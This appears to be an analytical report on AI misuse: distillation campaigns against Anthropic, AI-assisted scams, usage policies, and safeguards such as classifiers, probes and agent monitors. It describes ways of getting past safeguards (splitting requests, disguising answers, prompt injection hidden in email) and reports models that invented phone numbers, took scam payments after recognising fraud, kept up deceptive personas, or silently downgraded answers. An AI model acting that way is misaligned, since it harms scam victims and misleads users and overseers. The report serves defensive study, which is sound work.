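At Alibaba's reported peak, a little under 3 million exchanges a day came from a little over 3,500 accounts. That is at most about 860 per account, or roughly one every 100 seconds, day and night. No one types that much, but a developer's coding agent could easily match it, because it may send a separate request for each step of a task. A daily limit low enough to stop these accounts would also stop some honest developers.

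The other campaigns that Anthropic has described in enough detail to judge were even harder to spot from a single account. In one of them, Anthropic says, the Chinese lab Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) used 273 accounts to process Claude's reasoning for training.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
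| Zhipu, reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

These averages assume every account was active for the whole period, which is unlikely, so some accounts must have been busier on some days. But an account that sends six requests a day looks like a casual user's, so no limit on individual accounts would have caught Moonshot's relay without also catching many ordinary users.

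The content of a single request may not be enough to identify data extraction. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which many legitimate customers might send. It becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in matching patterns. Anthropic compared internet addresses and technical details of the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same behaviour on their services.

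Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a set of accounts before it acts, so that it can ban them together. Even that may not be enough. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Linking new accounts to banned ones is also difficult.

Judging accounts in groups also risks penalising people who were wrongly grouped. Anthropic found that proxy networks mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and that several labs used one network at once. Some of the unrelated customers may not have known that their access was unauthorised. When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as resale, it can ask account holders to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. Someone who was wrongly grouped may therefore be able to keep their account if they are willing to hand over identity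 documents.

Technical measures can also limit extraction in ways that a rule cannot. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect extraction attempts, and Claude now summarises its reasoning, so a stolen transcript is less useful for training. These measures make distillation harder but don't stop it. One lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab built a larger campaign around the few that worked. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills because of that model's safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and to another US company's model, which it judged to be less well protected.

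### The replies from China

The companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September accusations, and DeepSeek had not answered a request sent outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Alibaba had not responded to questions about the June letter when Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

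Chinese officials have said more, though mostly in response to the US government. In July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The ministry responded again on 9 September, after US agencies had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the accusations groundless and distillation "essentially a neutral technical means". The spokesperson added that some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. Anthropic published its September report on 10 September, so the ministry was not responding to its figures.

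Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, made much the same argument to Chen and Zhang in June. He called distillation a widely used technique and said the accusations were meant to hold back China's technology. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime among the labs it accused.

Both sides agree that distillation is common. 林 reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models. The same article cites Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who defended the value of learning from other models but said that anyone who breaches privacy or a contract in the process should be held accountable. Fortune (2026) describes the dispute as being about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

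They disagree about the facts too, and outsiders can check only some of them. In July, several researchers told the South China Morning Post that the claims about Kimi K3 lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report is far more specific, with dates, numbers of accounts and descriptions of individual cases. But Anthropic holds the logs and competes with the companies it accuses. Reuters presented the figures as allegations in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

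Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of leading American models to train rivals, in increasingly sophisticated ways. This makes Anthropic's claims more plausible, but it doesn't show who opened the fraudulent accounts.

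A lab that had paid for access under its own name and was accused only of training on the answers could fairly argue that distillation is standard practice, though it could still lose its account for breaking the training clause. That argument does not address the claims about stolen payment cards or explain why Anthropic has a Kimi customer's code.

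## Prohibiting fraud and recognising it in use

Using stolen payment cards, as in Anthropic's distillation cases, is a fraud against the AI company itself, though most fraud rules are meant for users who get a model's help to deceive somebody else. Anthropic's section on platform abuse bans stolen, fraudulent or unauthorised payment methods, while its section on fraud bans scams, phishing and similar schemes. OpenAI's and Google's usage policies don't mention payment, but both companies could try to apply their broader bans on illegal activity.

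Fraud against an AI company and fraud committed with its chatbot leave evidence in different places. When someone pays with a stolen card, the company loses the money and can often detect the fraud from its billing records without reading any conversations. When someone uses the chatbot to cheat a pensioner, other companies usually hold the records of the victim and the payment.

### What the clauses cover

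OpenAI bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and gives no further detail. It is more specific about ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and act on them for a user. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) lists phishing, fake storefronts and false reviews, and also forbids users from concealing the role of AI in an interaction. Anthropic names many more schemes in its general policy, including counterfeit goods, pyramid schemes and bots that claim to be human.

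| Type of fraud | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | Named | Named | Named |
| Phishing | Named for ChatGPT agent | Named, including websites that mimic real ones | Named |
| Impersonation | Named | Named, except for clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction | Named, if undisclosed and meant to deceive |
| Forged documents | No specific clause | Named, including IDs and financial or employment records | No specific clause |
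| Fake reviews | Named for ChatGPT agent | Named | No specific clause |
| Payment fraud against the service | No specific clause | Named | No specific clause |

General bans on deception make these gaps less important. Someone who forges a payslip to deceive a landlord breaks all three policies, because OpenAI bans deceit and Google bans "other deceptive actions". A specific clause helps when the user denies any plan to deceive. Anthropic forbids creating falsified documents whatever their purpose, so it wouldn't have to show what a fake payslip was for, but the same rule could apply to someone making a film prop.

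Google's help page, the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, describes several kinds of misuse as attempts to generate forbidden content, but it describes fraud as "using generated content" to deceive people. Under this wording, the offence is what a user does after leaving the chatbot, where Google may not be able to see it.

### Why the wording of a message is not enough

Many scam messages read like ordinary business writing. A fraudster and a fraud-awareness trainer might both request the same bank notice, for example. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, conclude that it is generally impossible to tell the intention behind a message from its content, because malicious and legitimate messages "can be identical in form". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar "gray zone" of requests for tasks that could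 support a scam, such as translating text or creating a website, which may be innocent or abusive depending on context.

A model can refuse when the user reveals a harmful purpose. In one of Anthropic's September 2026 cases, an Iranian user was building malware and phishing pages, and Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the project into smaller tasks across later sessions. A request for a login page looks like ordinary web development if nothing in the session shows whose passwords the page will collect.

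AI is fairly good at recognising many scams that someone shows it. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026), AI correctly identified 83 of 84 invoice scams and 120 of 121 package-delivery scams, but only 67 of 92 online-shop scams. These figures don't show how well AI would separate fake invoices from real ones, since a filter that flagged every invoice would have caught all 84 fakes.

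Potential victims also often enter scam wording into AI tools. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them. A filter that blocked every conversation containing a scam message could therefore stop more people from checking a suspicious text than from sending one.

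Some scams begin with messages that don't look suspicious. *PreScam* (2026) uses victims' reports to reconstruct 11,573 scam conversations, and describes how investment, job and romance scammers manipulate people gradually over many messages. A model that helps with the first few messages may be given only small talk.

### Tests of whether models will help

Heiding and Lermen tested six models in 2025 with 40 prompts each. Some prompts were open requests for phishing emails, some gave no criminal purpose, and others included false justifications or false claims that the model's safeguards were off. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify whether each answer contained harmful content. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each complied with 70% or more of the prompts in at least one category.

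One prompt without a stated purpose asked for a message from a distressed grandchild who needed money quickly. The researchers counted a usable answer as a failure, but a real grandchild might ask for the same message, so the figures for that category partly measure how often models refuse requests that could be ordinary.

The researchers also sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, who had agreed to take part in a study about email. Twelve of them (11%) clicked a link. The link led to an explanation of the study, so the result doesn't show how many would have handed over money or a password. It also doesn't show which chatbots are better at deceiving people, as Carrier Management (2025) points out.

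A newer test, *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), covers a whole scam conversation. In it, ten models played a seller who offered free patio furniture on Facebook Marketplace and asked for a delivery fee in advance. In the real version of this scam, the furniture never arrives. The instructions contained no jailbreak and told the model in plain terms to discourage pickup, accept payment only through certain apps and get the buyer to send money.

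The same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from credulous to guarded. Each model had 30 conversations with each type of buyer, for 1,200 in total. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of them, or 61%.

| Model playing the seller | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left or no clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
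| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 89 | 12 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusal rates would be a poor guide to these results. Claude Opus 5.5 refused only three times and warned the buyer four times, but it usually let the buyer pay on delivery, which defeats the scam. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5 allowed this mostly with the guarded buyer, who wanted evidence of a real, findable person before paying. Kimi K3 made up a phone number in 16 conversations with this buyer, and the buyer paid in all 16.

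The instructions never told the seller that the furniture didn't exist, so a model could take the role for an honest one, though a seller who discourages pickup and insists on payment by app should arouse suspicion. The 61% is therefore a poor measure of willingness to commit fraud knowingly. The invented phone numbers are more worrying, as are the 133 conversations in which the model recognised a possible scam but took the money anyway. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver". Squire argues that models should consider the risk to the other person rather than their own honesty.

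The buyers' behaviour is less informative, because the buyer was a model and knew it was in a simulation. Squire warns against treating the payment rates as estimates for real people, and the test covered only one scam in one language. The cost is easier to apply to real fraud. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment, while the fee was $35 or $70.

The two tests are too different to show a trend in overall safety. Grok does appear to have become stricter, since Grok 4 was among the four more compliant models in 2025 and Grok 4.7 refused all 120 conversations in 2026. Claude and GPT did comparatively well when many of the prompts were openly dishonest, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro usually took the money when the instructions looked like a seller's. Researchers are now testing whether a model will talk to a victim until the money arrives, as well as whether it will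 write the first message.

### Signals outside the message

Investigators can often recognise a scam from the other requests a user makes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a romance scam whose operators asked ChatGPT for daily reports on their victims. Each report included a "kill" value, the amount the operators hoped to take in the final payment. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

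Most signals are less obvious, and no company can see all of them.

| Signal | Who is best placed to see it |
|---|---|
| A stated plan to deceive | The model and the safety classifier |
| A list of targets with amounts to extract | The model if the user pastes it in, or the provider's reviewers |
| One user writing as many different people | The platform or provider, by comparing conversations |
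| Unusual volume | The platform or provider |
| Accounts with shared payment cards or registration details | The company that holds the accounts |
| Fake firms and recently created websites | Investigators who check public records |
| Unwanted messages and complaints | Messaging services, social networks and app stores |
| Payments from victims | Banks and payment apps |

Each signal can have an innocent explanation. A game studio may write for hundreds of characters, and a sales team keeps lists of people with an estimated value beside each name. OpenAI compares the romance scam's workflow to a sales programme. Several signals together are more convincing, especially when one comes from outside the conversations. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), for example, someone had reportedly also sent phishing messages from the email address behind one ChatGPT account.

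Providers can miss scams that outsiders notice. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote technology jobs under false pretences. Anthropic found many of their accounts through public reporting, then found more by sharing information privately with others.

### Anthropic's dating-app case

The largest scam in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved a Chinese app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages as the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. During two weeks in April, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio targeted users in the United States, who had to buy in-app coins once they used up their allotted messages and matches.

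The studio mixed about three personas with every real person. The real people handled video calls and followed users on social media, which made the apps seem authentic. They earned money for each message or call, and a smaller model from another company suggested replies for them to tap. A third company's model made profile pictures. The apps also showed users fake likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

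Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or around 500 per persona. Each persona therefore sent about 36 a day, which would be normal for a companion chatbot. Anthropic says the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange".

The safeguards deserve some criticism, because the instructions told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. A companion app might also tell its model to stay in character, but its users would know they had chosen a chatbot. Claude couldn't see the advertising that presented these personas as human. Even so, Anthropic's policy forbids making people believe they are talking to a human, so an instruction never to admit to being a bot is a reason to look at the app. In a few of the conversations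 Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but it carried on as the persona.

Anthropic does not say how it first noticed the operation. Most of the accounts used Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often disrupt such accounts. The operation's fraudulent use of the service may therefore have helped expose its scams against the public.

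Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including a group of throwaway organisations and accounts held by employees. It told the other AI companies what it had found and gave Apple and Google details of the apps, which the studio had designed to hide some features from app-store reviewers. Anthropic does not say how much money users lost, or whether the apps closed or switched to another model.

### OpenAI's scam cases

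OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a network that the company found after a tip from WhatsApp. The network very likely operated from Cambodia and ran romance, investment, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time. Its members used ChatGPT to create personas, write and translate messages, and make images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. Some victims believed they were paying a fine for a serious crime, while others paid fees to unlock winnings that didn't exist.

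OpenAI banned the accounts, shared information with the authorities and other companies, and tried to make it harder for the group to return. The total losses are unknown. The scammers' messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets and some people lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. It also couldn't tell how many of the scammers were working voluntarily. The network kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts.

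The February romance scam, which OpenAI called Date Bait, used more automation. Scammers promoted a fake dating agency to Indonesian men in social media adverts. A chatbot built on OpenAI's API then posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where human scammers used ChatGPT to press them for larger and larger payments. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. It thinks the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but again the evidence came mainly from the scammers.

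In a second February case, False Witness, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. They used ChatGPT to make fake registration records and a New York bar membership card, and asked for fees in advance. OpenAI could check more in this case. It found no evidence that the firms had licences, and some of their street addresses didn't seem to exist. The FBI and at least one real law firm had also issued public warnings.

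Anthropic could count the dating apps' personas and users because Claude held the conversations. The Cambodian network in OpenAI's report held its conversations on apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, so OpenAI saw mainly what the scammers brought to ChatGPT. The numbers of people in the two companies' reports are therefore hard to compare. Neither company could say how much money victims lost.

Both companies had reported similar fraud in 2025. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and Anthropic had found a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers. The dating-app studio went further by letting Claude hold thousands of conversations without a person approving each reply.

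### One debt reminder, two senders

Suppose a user asks for a polite letter telling a customer that a $240 loan payment is two weeks late, with a link to pay by Friday. The letter is a lawful reminder if the lender sends it, the debt is real and the details are correct, but it is an attempt to steal the money if an impostor sends it.

The model receives the request and any instructions from the platform. It has good reason to refuse if the user admits having no connection with the lender, but an impostor can leave that out. A safer draft would tell the customer to check the debt by calling the number on their loan agreement. An honest lender loses little by including this line. An impostor can easily delete it, so it protects customers only when the impostor fails to do so.

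A classifier that reads the same conversation has little additional evidence. The provider can compare conversations, but a large lender may send thousands of reminders a month, so volume alone is weak evidence of fraud. Letters in the names of six unrelated lenders are more suspicious, though a debt-collection agency might write them legitimately. If all six letters direct payments to one newly created website that none of the lenders mentions, an innocent explanation becomes much less likely. The provider would need to look beyond the text to learn that the website is new and that the lenders don't mention it.

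A platform that makes accounting software may have verified the lender's business and may hold the loan records, so it could check that the customer exists and owes $240 before it sends anything. A general writing app would know only what the user typed. The bank that receives the payments can see who owns the account, and the customer may know at once that there is no loan.

Anthropic bans "abusive debt collection", so a genuine lender who asks Claude to threaten a customer's family would violate the policy even though the debt is real. Claude can refuse such a request based on its wording alone.

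## Refusing or blocking a request as it arrives

A trained refusal or a safety classifier can stop a request as it arrives. Some classifiers examine the user's message or the model's answer. Others, called probes, examine the numbers the model computes while it works. Instead of refusing a flagged request, a company can hold back the answer during a slower check or send the request to a less capable model.

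A company can switch off the classifiers and leave the trained refusals in place. In some of its 2026 cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic ran Claude models with their safety training but without the usual classifiers and monitoring.

| Method | Added cost | Added delay | What the user sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | None per request | None | A refusal in the model's own words | Jailbreaks and requests that hide their purpose |
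| Classifier on input or output | 23.7% more computing in Anthropic's first version | Depends on whether the answer waits for the check | A block, or an answer that stops partway | Harm that shows only when question and answer are read together |
| Probe | Very little computing, though one test needed extra hardware to keep full speed | About a tenth of a second in the same test | The same as for a classifier | Attackers who adapt to it and, in some designs, harm buried in long inputs |
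| Delayed output | The cost of the extra check | Longer than usual, with no published figure | A notice that a check is running | Whatever the extra check misses |
| Rerouting | Little beyond the classifier that triggers it | No published figure | An answer from a weaker model, with or without a notice | Whatever the classifier misses, and harm within the weaker model's ability |

### Trained refusals

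A model trained to refuse requests can do so without a separate program. It can also explain the refusal and offer a safer version of the task, which a standard block message can't do. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page about the older GPT-5.3-Codex coding model, describes training the model to refuse "clearly malicious requests" such as stealing credentials.

The main weakness of model refusals is that the user is talking to the same model that decides whether to refuse, so a jailbreak that changes the model's judgment also gets the answer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training methods are not robust enough for a company to rely on refusals alone.

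Models also answer some requests that they can recognise as harmful. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked models to classify prompts and separately asked them to respond to the same prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had correctly classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Both models are now old, but the result explains why a separate check can help even when the same model performs it.

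### Classifiers that read the conversation

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples based on written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it needed 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of queries. The classifiers target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so these results may not carry over to fraud.

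That version used one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this separation by splitting a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless, or by having the model disguise its answer. These tricks also made the model less capable, so an attacker who gets past the filter this way may receive a worse answer. On a test of advanced science questions, one trick cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

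The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the question and answer together and keeps checking as the model writes. It cost 50% more to run. To save money, they put a cheaper check in front, which can flag freely because a flag only sends the exchange to the better classifier. In the final version, this first check is a probe.

| System | Computing cost compared with the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
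|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is large and convincing. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed. The evidence that it is also the hardest to defeat is weaker, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. They found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the previous version. At the earlier rate, they would have expected fewer than two on the final system, so finding only one could easily be luck. No tester found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight of the test's weapons questions.

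Anthropic says the final system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define that figure as the share of all queries refused. They measured it in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring real traffic without acting on the result. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. At a rate of 0.05%, the system would refuse 500 of every million queries, and the researchers don't report how many of those refusals would have been correct. Anthropic bases its claim of an 87% drop in the refusal rate on the 0.38% reported for the original system. In the researchers' own comparison, the older pair refused only 0.073%.

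A platform that buys or downloads a classifier may get much weaker protection. In 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues tested five specialised products and also asked six general models whether each prompt was harmful. Their benchmark, BELLS, had 990 plainly worded prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. GPT-4 flagged about 87% of harmful prompts, whether or not they were disguised, and 1.5% of harmless ones. NVIDIA's NeMo, the best of the specialised products, flagged 18.9% of the harmless prompts, plus or minus 14 points.

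| Classifier | Plainly worded fraud requests flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% |
| NeMo | 90.0% |
| Lakera | 83.3% |
| LangKit | 26.7% |
| LLM Guard | 3.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% |

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard did detect some elaborate jailbreaks. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that such products could detect the typical form of a jailbreak but not what makes a request harmful. Their benchmark covered only single messages, and they had no access to the systems that large AI companies run in-house. Both the products and the models have changed since, so the figures are mainly a reason for a platform to test a filter on plain requests before relying on it.

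### Probes

As a model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The simplest probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until harmful conversations in a labelled collection score high and harmless ones score low.

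A probe uses activations the model already computes, so it adds very little work. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Kramár and colleagues warn that checking every interaction with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost.

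A single odd word can push the score up, so Cunningham and colleagues average it over neighbouring tokens. But averaging over a whole document can hide a short harmful passage among thousands of harmless words. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Their newer designs, which pick out the highest-scoring token or short stretch, worked better on long inputs, and Google now uses probes in Gemini. However, the techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

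Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage check that relies more on the probe than Anthropic's does. A very low probe score lets the request through, a very high score blocks it, and a language model classifies the requests in between. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

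A company also has to choose when the probe runs. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that can run it in two ways. An inline probe can stop the request before the model generates the next token, but the model must wait for it. A probe that runs alongside the model adds no delay, but the user may already have part of the answer when the probe flags the request. If an inline check takes too long, the software can let the request through, which leaves a gap in protection, or block it, in which case a fault in the probe could lock out every user.

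Only a company with access to the model's activations can use a probe. A retailer that uses a model through an API normally receives only the text, so it has to rely on its own text filters and any safeguards the provider runs.

### Holding the answer back or changing the model

A slower check can be more careful, but the user has to wait. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says some answers in ChatGPT, Codex and the API may take longer than usual while an automated check runs. If the check finds the answer safe, the answer continues. Otherwise, the user may not receive the content. OpenAI says a notice about the check does not by itself mean it has found a violation.

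OpenAI also tells users that if a blocked request is allowed under its rules, they can try again with a narrower scope and leave out details they don't need. This partly answers whether rephrasing counts as circumvention, at least for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI adds that new wording "does not change whether a request is allowed".

Rerouting sends a request to a weaker model, which answers it instead. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used classifiers to look for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which had less cyber capability. The API's logs recorded which model had answered, and OpenAI was adding notices to its apps. Rerouting suits requests that are dangerous only with a very capable model, but it is a poor response to a request for a phishing email, which a weaker model can also write well.

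OpenAI applied some of these restrictions to whole accounts, and users could regain the stronger model by joining its trusted access programme. It said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. If the classifier flagged a developer by mistake, they would then get a worse answer to that one request, but their later, unrelated work would not be affected.

Users also care whether they are told when a request is downgraded, as Anthropic learned in June 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Claude Fable 5 silently downgraded some requests about advanced AI development, a practice Anthropic had disclosed in a 319-page safety document. After researchers protested, Anthropic said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and the API would give a reason for a refusal. It also apologised and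 said it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

Not telling users when a filter has acted can make it harder for attackers to learn which requests trigger it. But an honest user may blame their own prompt for a poor answer, or publish a test of one model without knowing that another model produced some of the answers. Users also can't report the filter's mistakes if they don't know it acted.

### A probe compared with text monitors

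The most detailed recent test of a probe comes from Reflection AI, which develops the Beam model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a probe trained on more than a million labelled chunks of agent sessions, where each chunk is a distinct request, action or explanation. The probe keeps a running memory of the session, unlike a simple linear probe, so earlier messages affect the score.

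They tested it on 6,282 other sessions and compared it with general models that read the text, including Kimi K3. For each system, they set a fixed threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
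| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged, from a separate dataset | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe was much better at finding the harmful chunks of a session, but barely better at deciding whether a session contained any harm. Some of its advantage on chunks came from flagging more chunks overall, although it also did better when the systems were compared at equal false-flag rates. Most of the chunks it wrongly flagged were in harmful sessions, and it flagged only 0.8% of chunks in wholly harmless ones.

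The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on labels made in the same way as those used to score it. A language model produced the labels by working through a long series of questions about each chunk. Kimi K3 had no such training and got one call per chunk. On the ordinary coding sessions, Kimi K3 made fewer mistakes, though there it scored whole sessions rather than monitoring them continuously.

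If the probe flags the right chunk during a live session, the company can block that step and let the rest of the work continue. The probe's first flag fell within the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful sessions. It came earlier in 279 and later in 795, and the probe flagged nothing in the other 168.

The researchers also replayed successful attacks that an automated attacker had made on Beam. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. But at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. The automated attacker had never been run against the probe, so a determined person who could keep trying to get past it might succeed more often.

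The probe needs little computation, but running it slowed the system somewhat more than that suggests, by an amount that depended on the hardware. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's four graphics processors, total output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but that is a quarter more hardware.

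### Tasks split into steps and instructions hidden in data

A request can look harmless because the user has split a harmful task into ordinary steps, or because the harmful instruction arrives later in an email or web page. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested 17 text-monitoring arrangements on both problems in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026). They used about 6,200 records of AI agents at work, including harmless versions and cases where the agent refused.

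The researchers measured how well each monitor ranked harmful records above harmless ones, where 1 is a perfect score and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. One monitor read the whole conversation and judged what was being requested in the messages. It scored 0.96 on split-up tasks but only 0.52 on prompt injection. When the researchers told it to judge the agent's current action instead, it scored 0.95 on split-up tasks and 0.99 on prompt injection.

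The design of the test explains the collapse. In the harmless prompt-injection records, the agent received the malicious instruction and ignored it. The same kind of hostile text therefore appeared in both the harmful and harmless records, and a monitor that reacted to the text could barely distinguish them. A company whose assistant reads email faces the same problem. If it blocks whenever hostile text appears, anyone who can email a customer can interrupt the assistant.

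The monitors' timing was worse than their ranking scores suggest. Pramod and colleagues credited a monitor only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. On split-up tasks, the monitors that judged actions did this in 33–50% of cases, and most of their failures were flags raised too early. An early flag prevents harm, but it may stop work that is still innocent and give a reviewer little evidence.

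With most of the models tested, the same kind of monitor flagged 28–48% of records in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. For live blocking, these flags are false alarms because the agent had already stopped. A company that also enforces its rules against attempts might still want to know about these cases.

One AI model wrote all the agents' responses and simulated the tools, and other models labelled where the harm began in the split-up tasks. When two models labelled the same 40 records, they chose exactly the same point in 67.5% of cases. The timing figures are therefore rough, but the collapse on prompt injection is too large for labelling errors to explain.

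### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false flags if misuse is rare. Suppose a service has a million sessions and 1,000 of them are harmful, a share chosen for easy arithmetic. A check that catches 93.1% of the harmful sessions flags 931 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 999,000 harmless sessions, that adds 49,950 false flags, and fewer than 2% of all its flags are correct.

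In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the check flags, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it flags, then:

share of flags that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When *p* is very small, the harmless sessions dominate the result.

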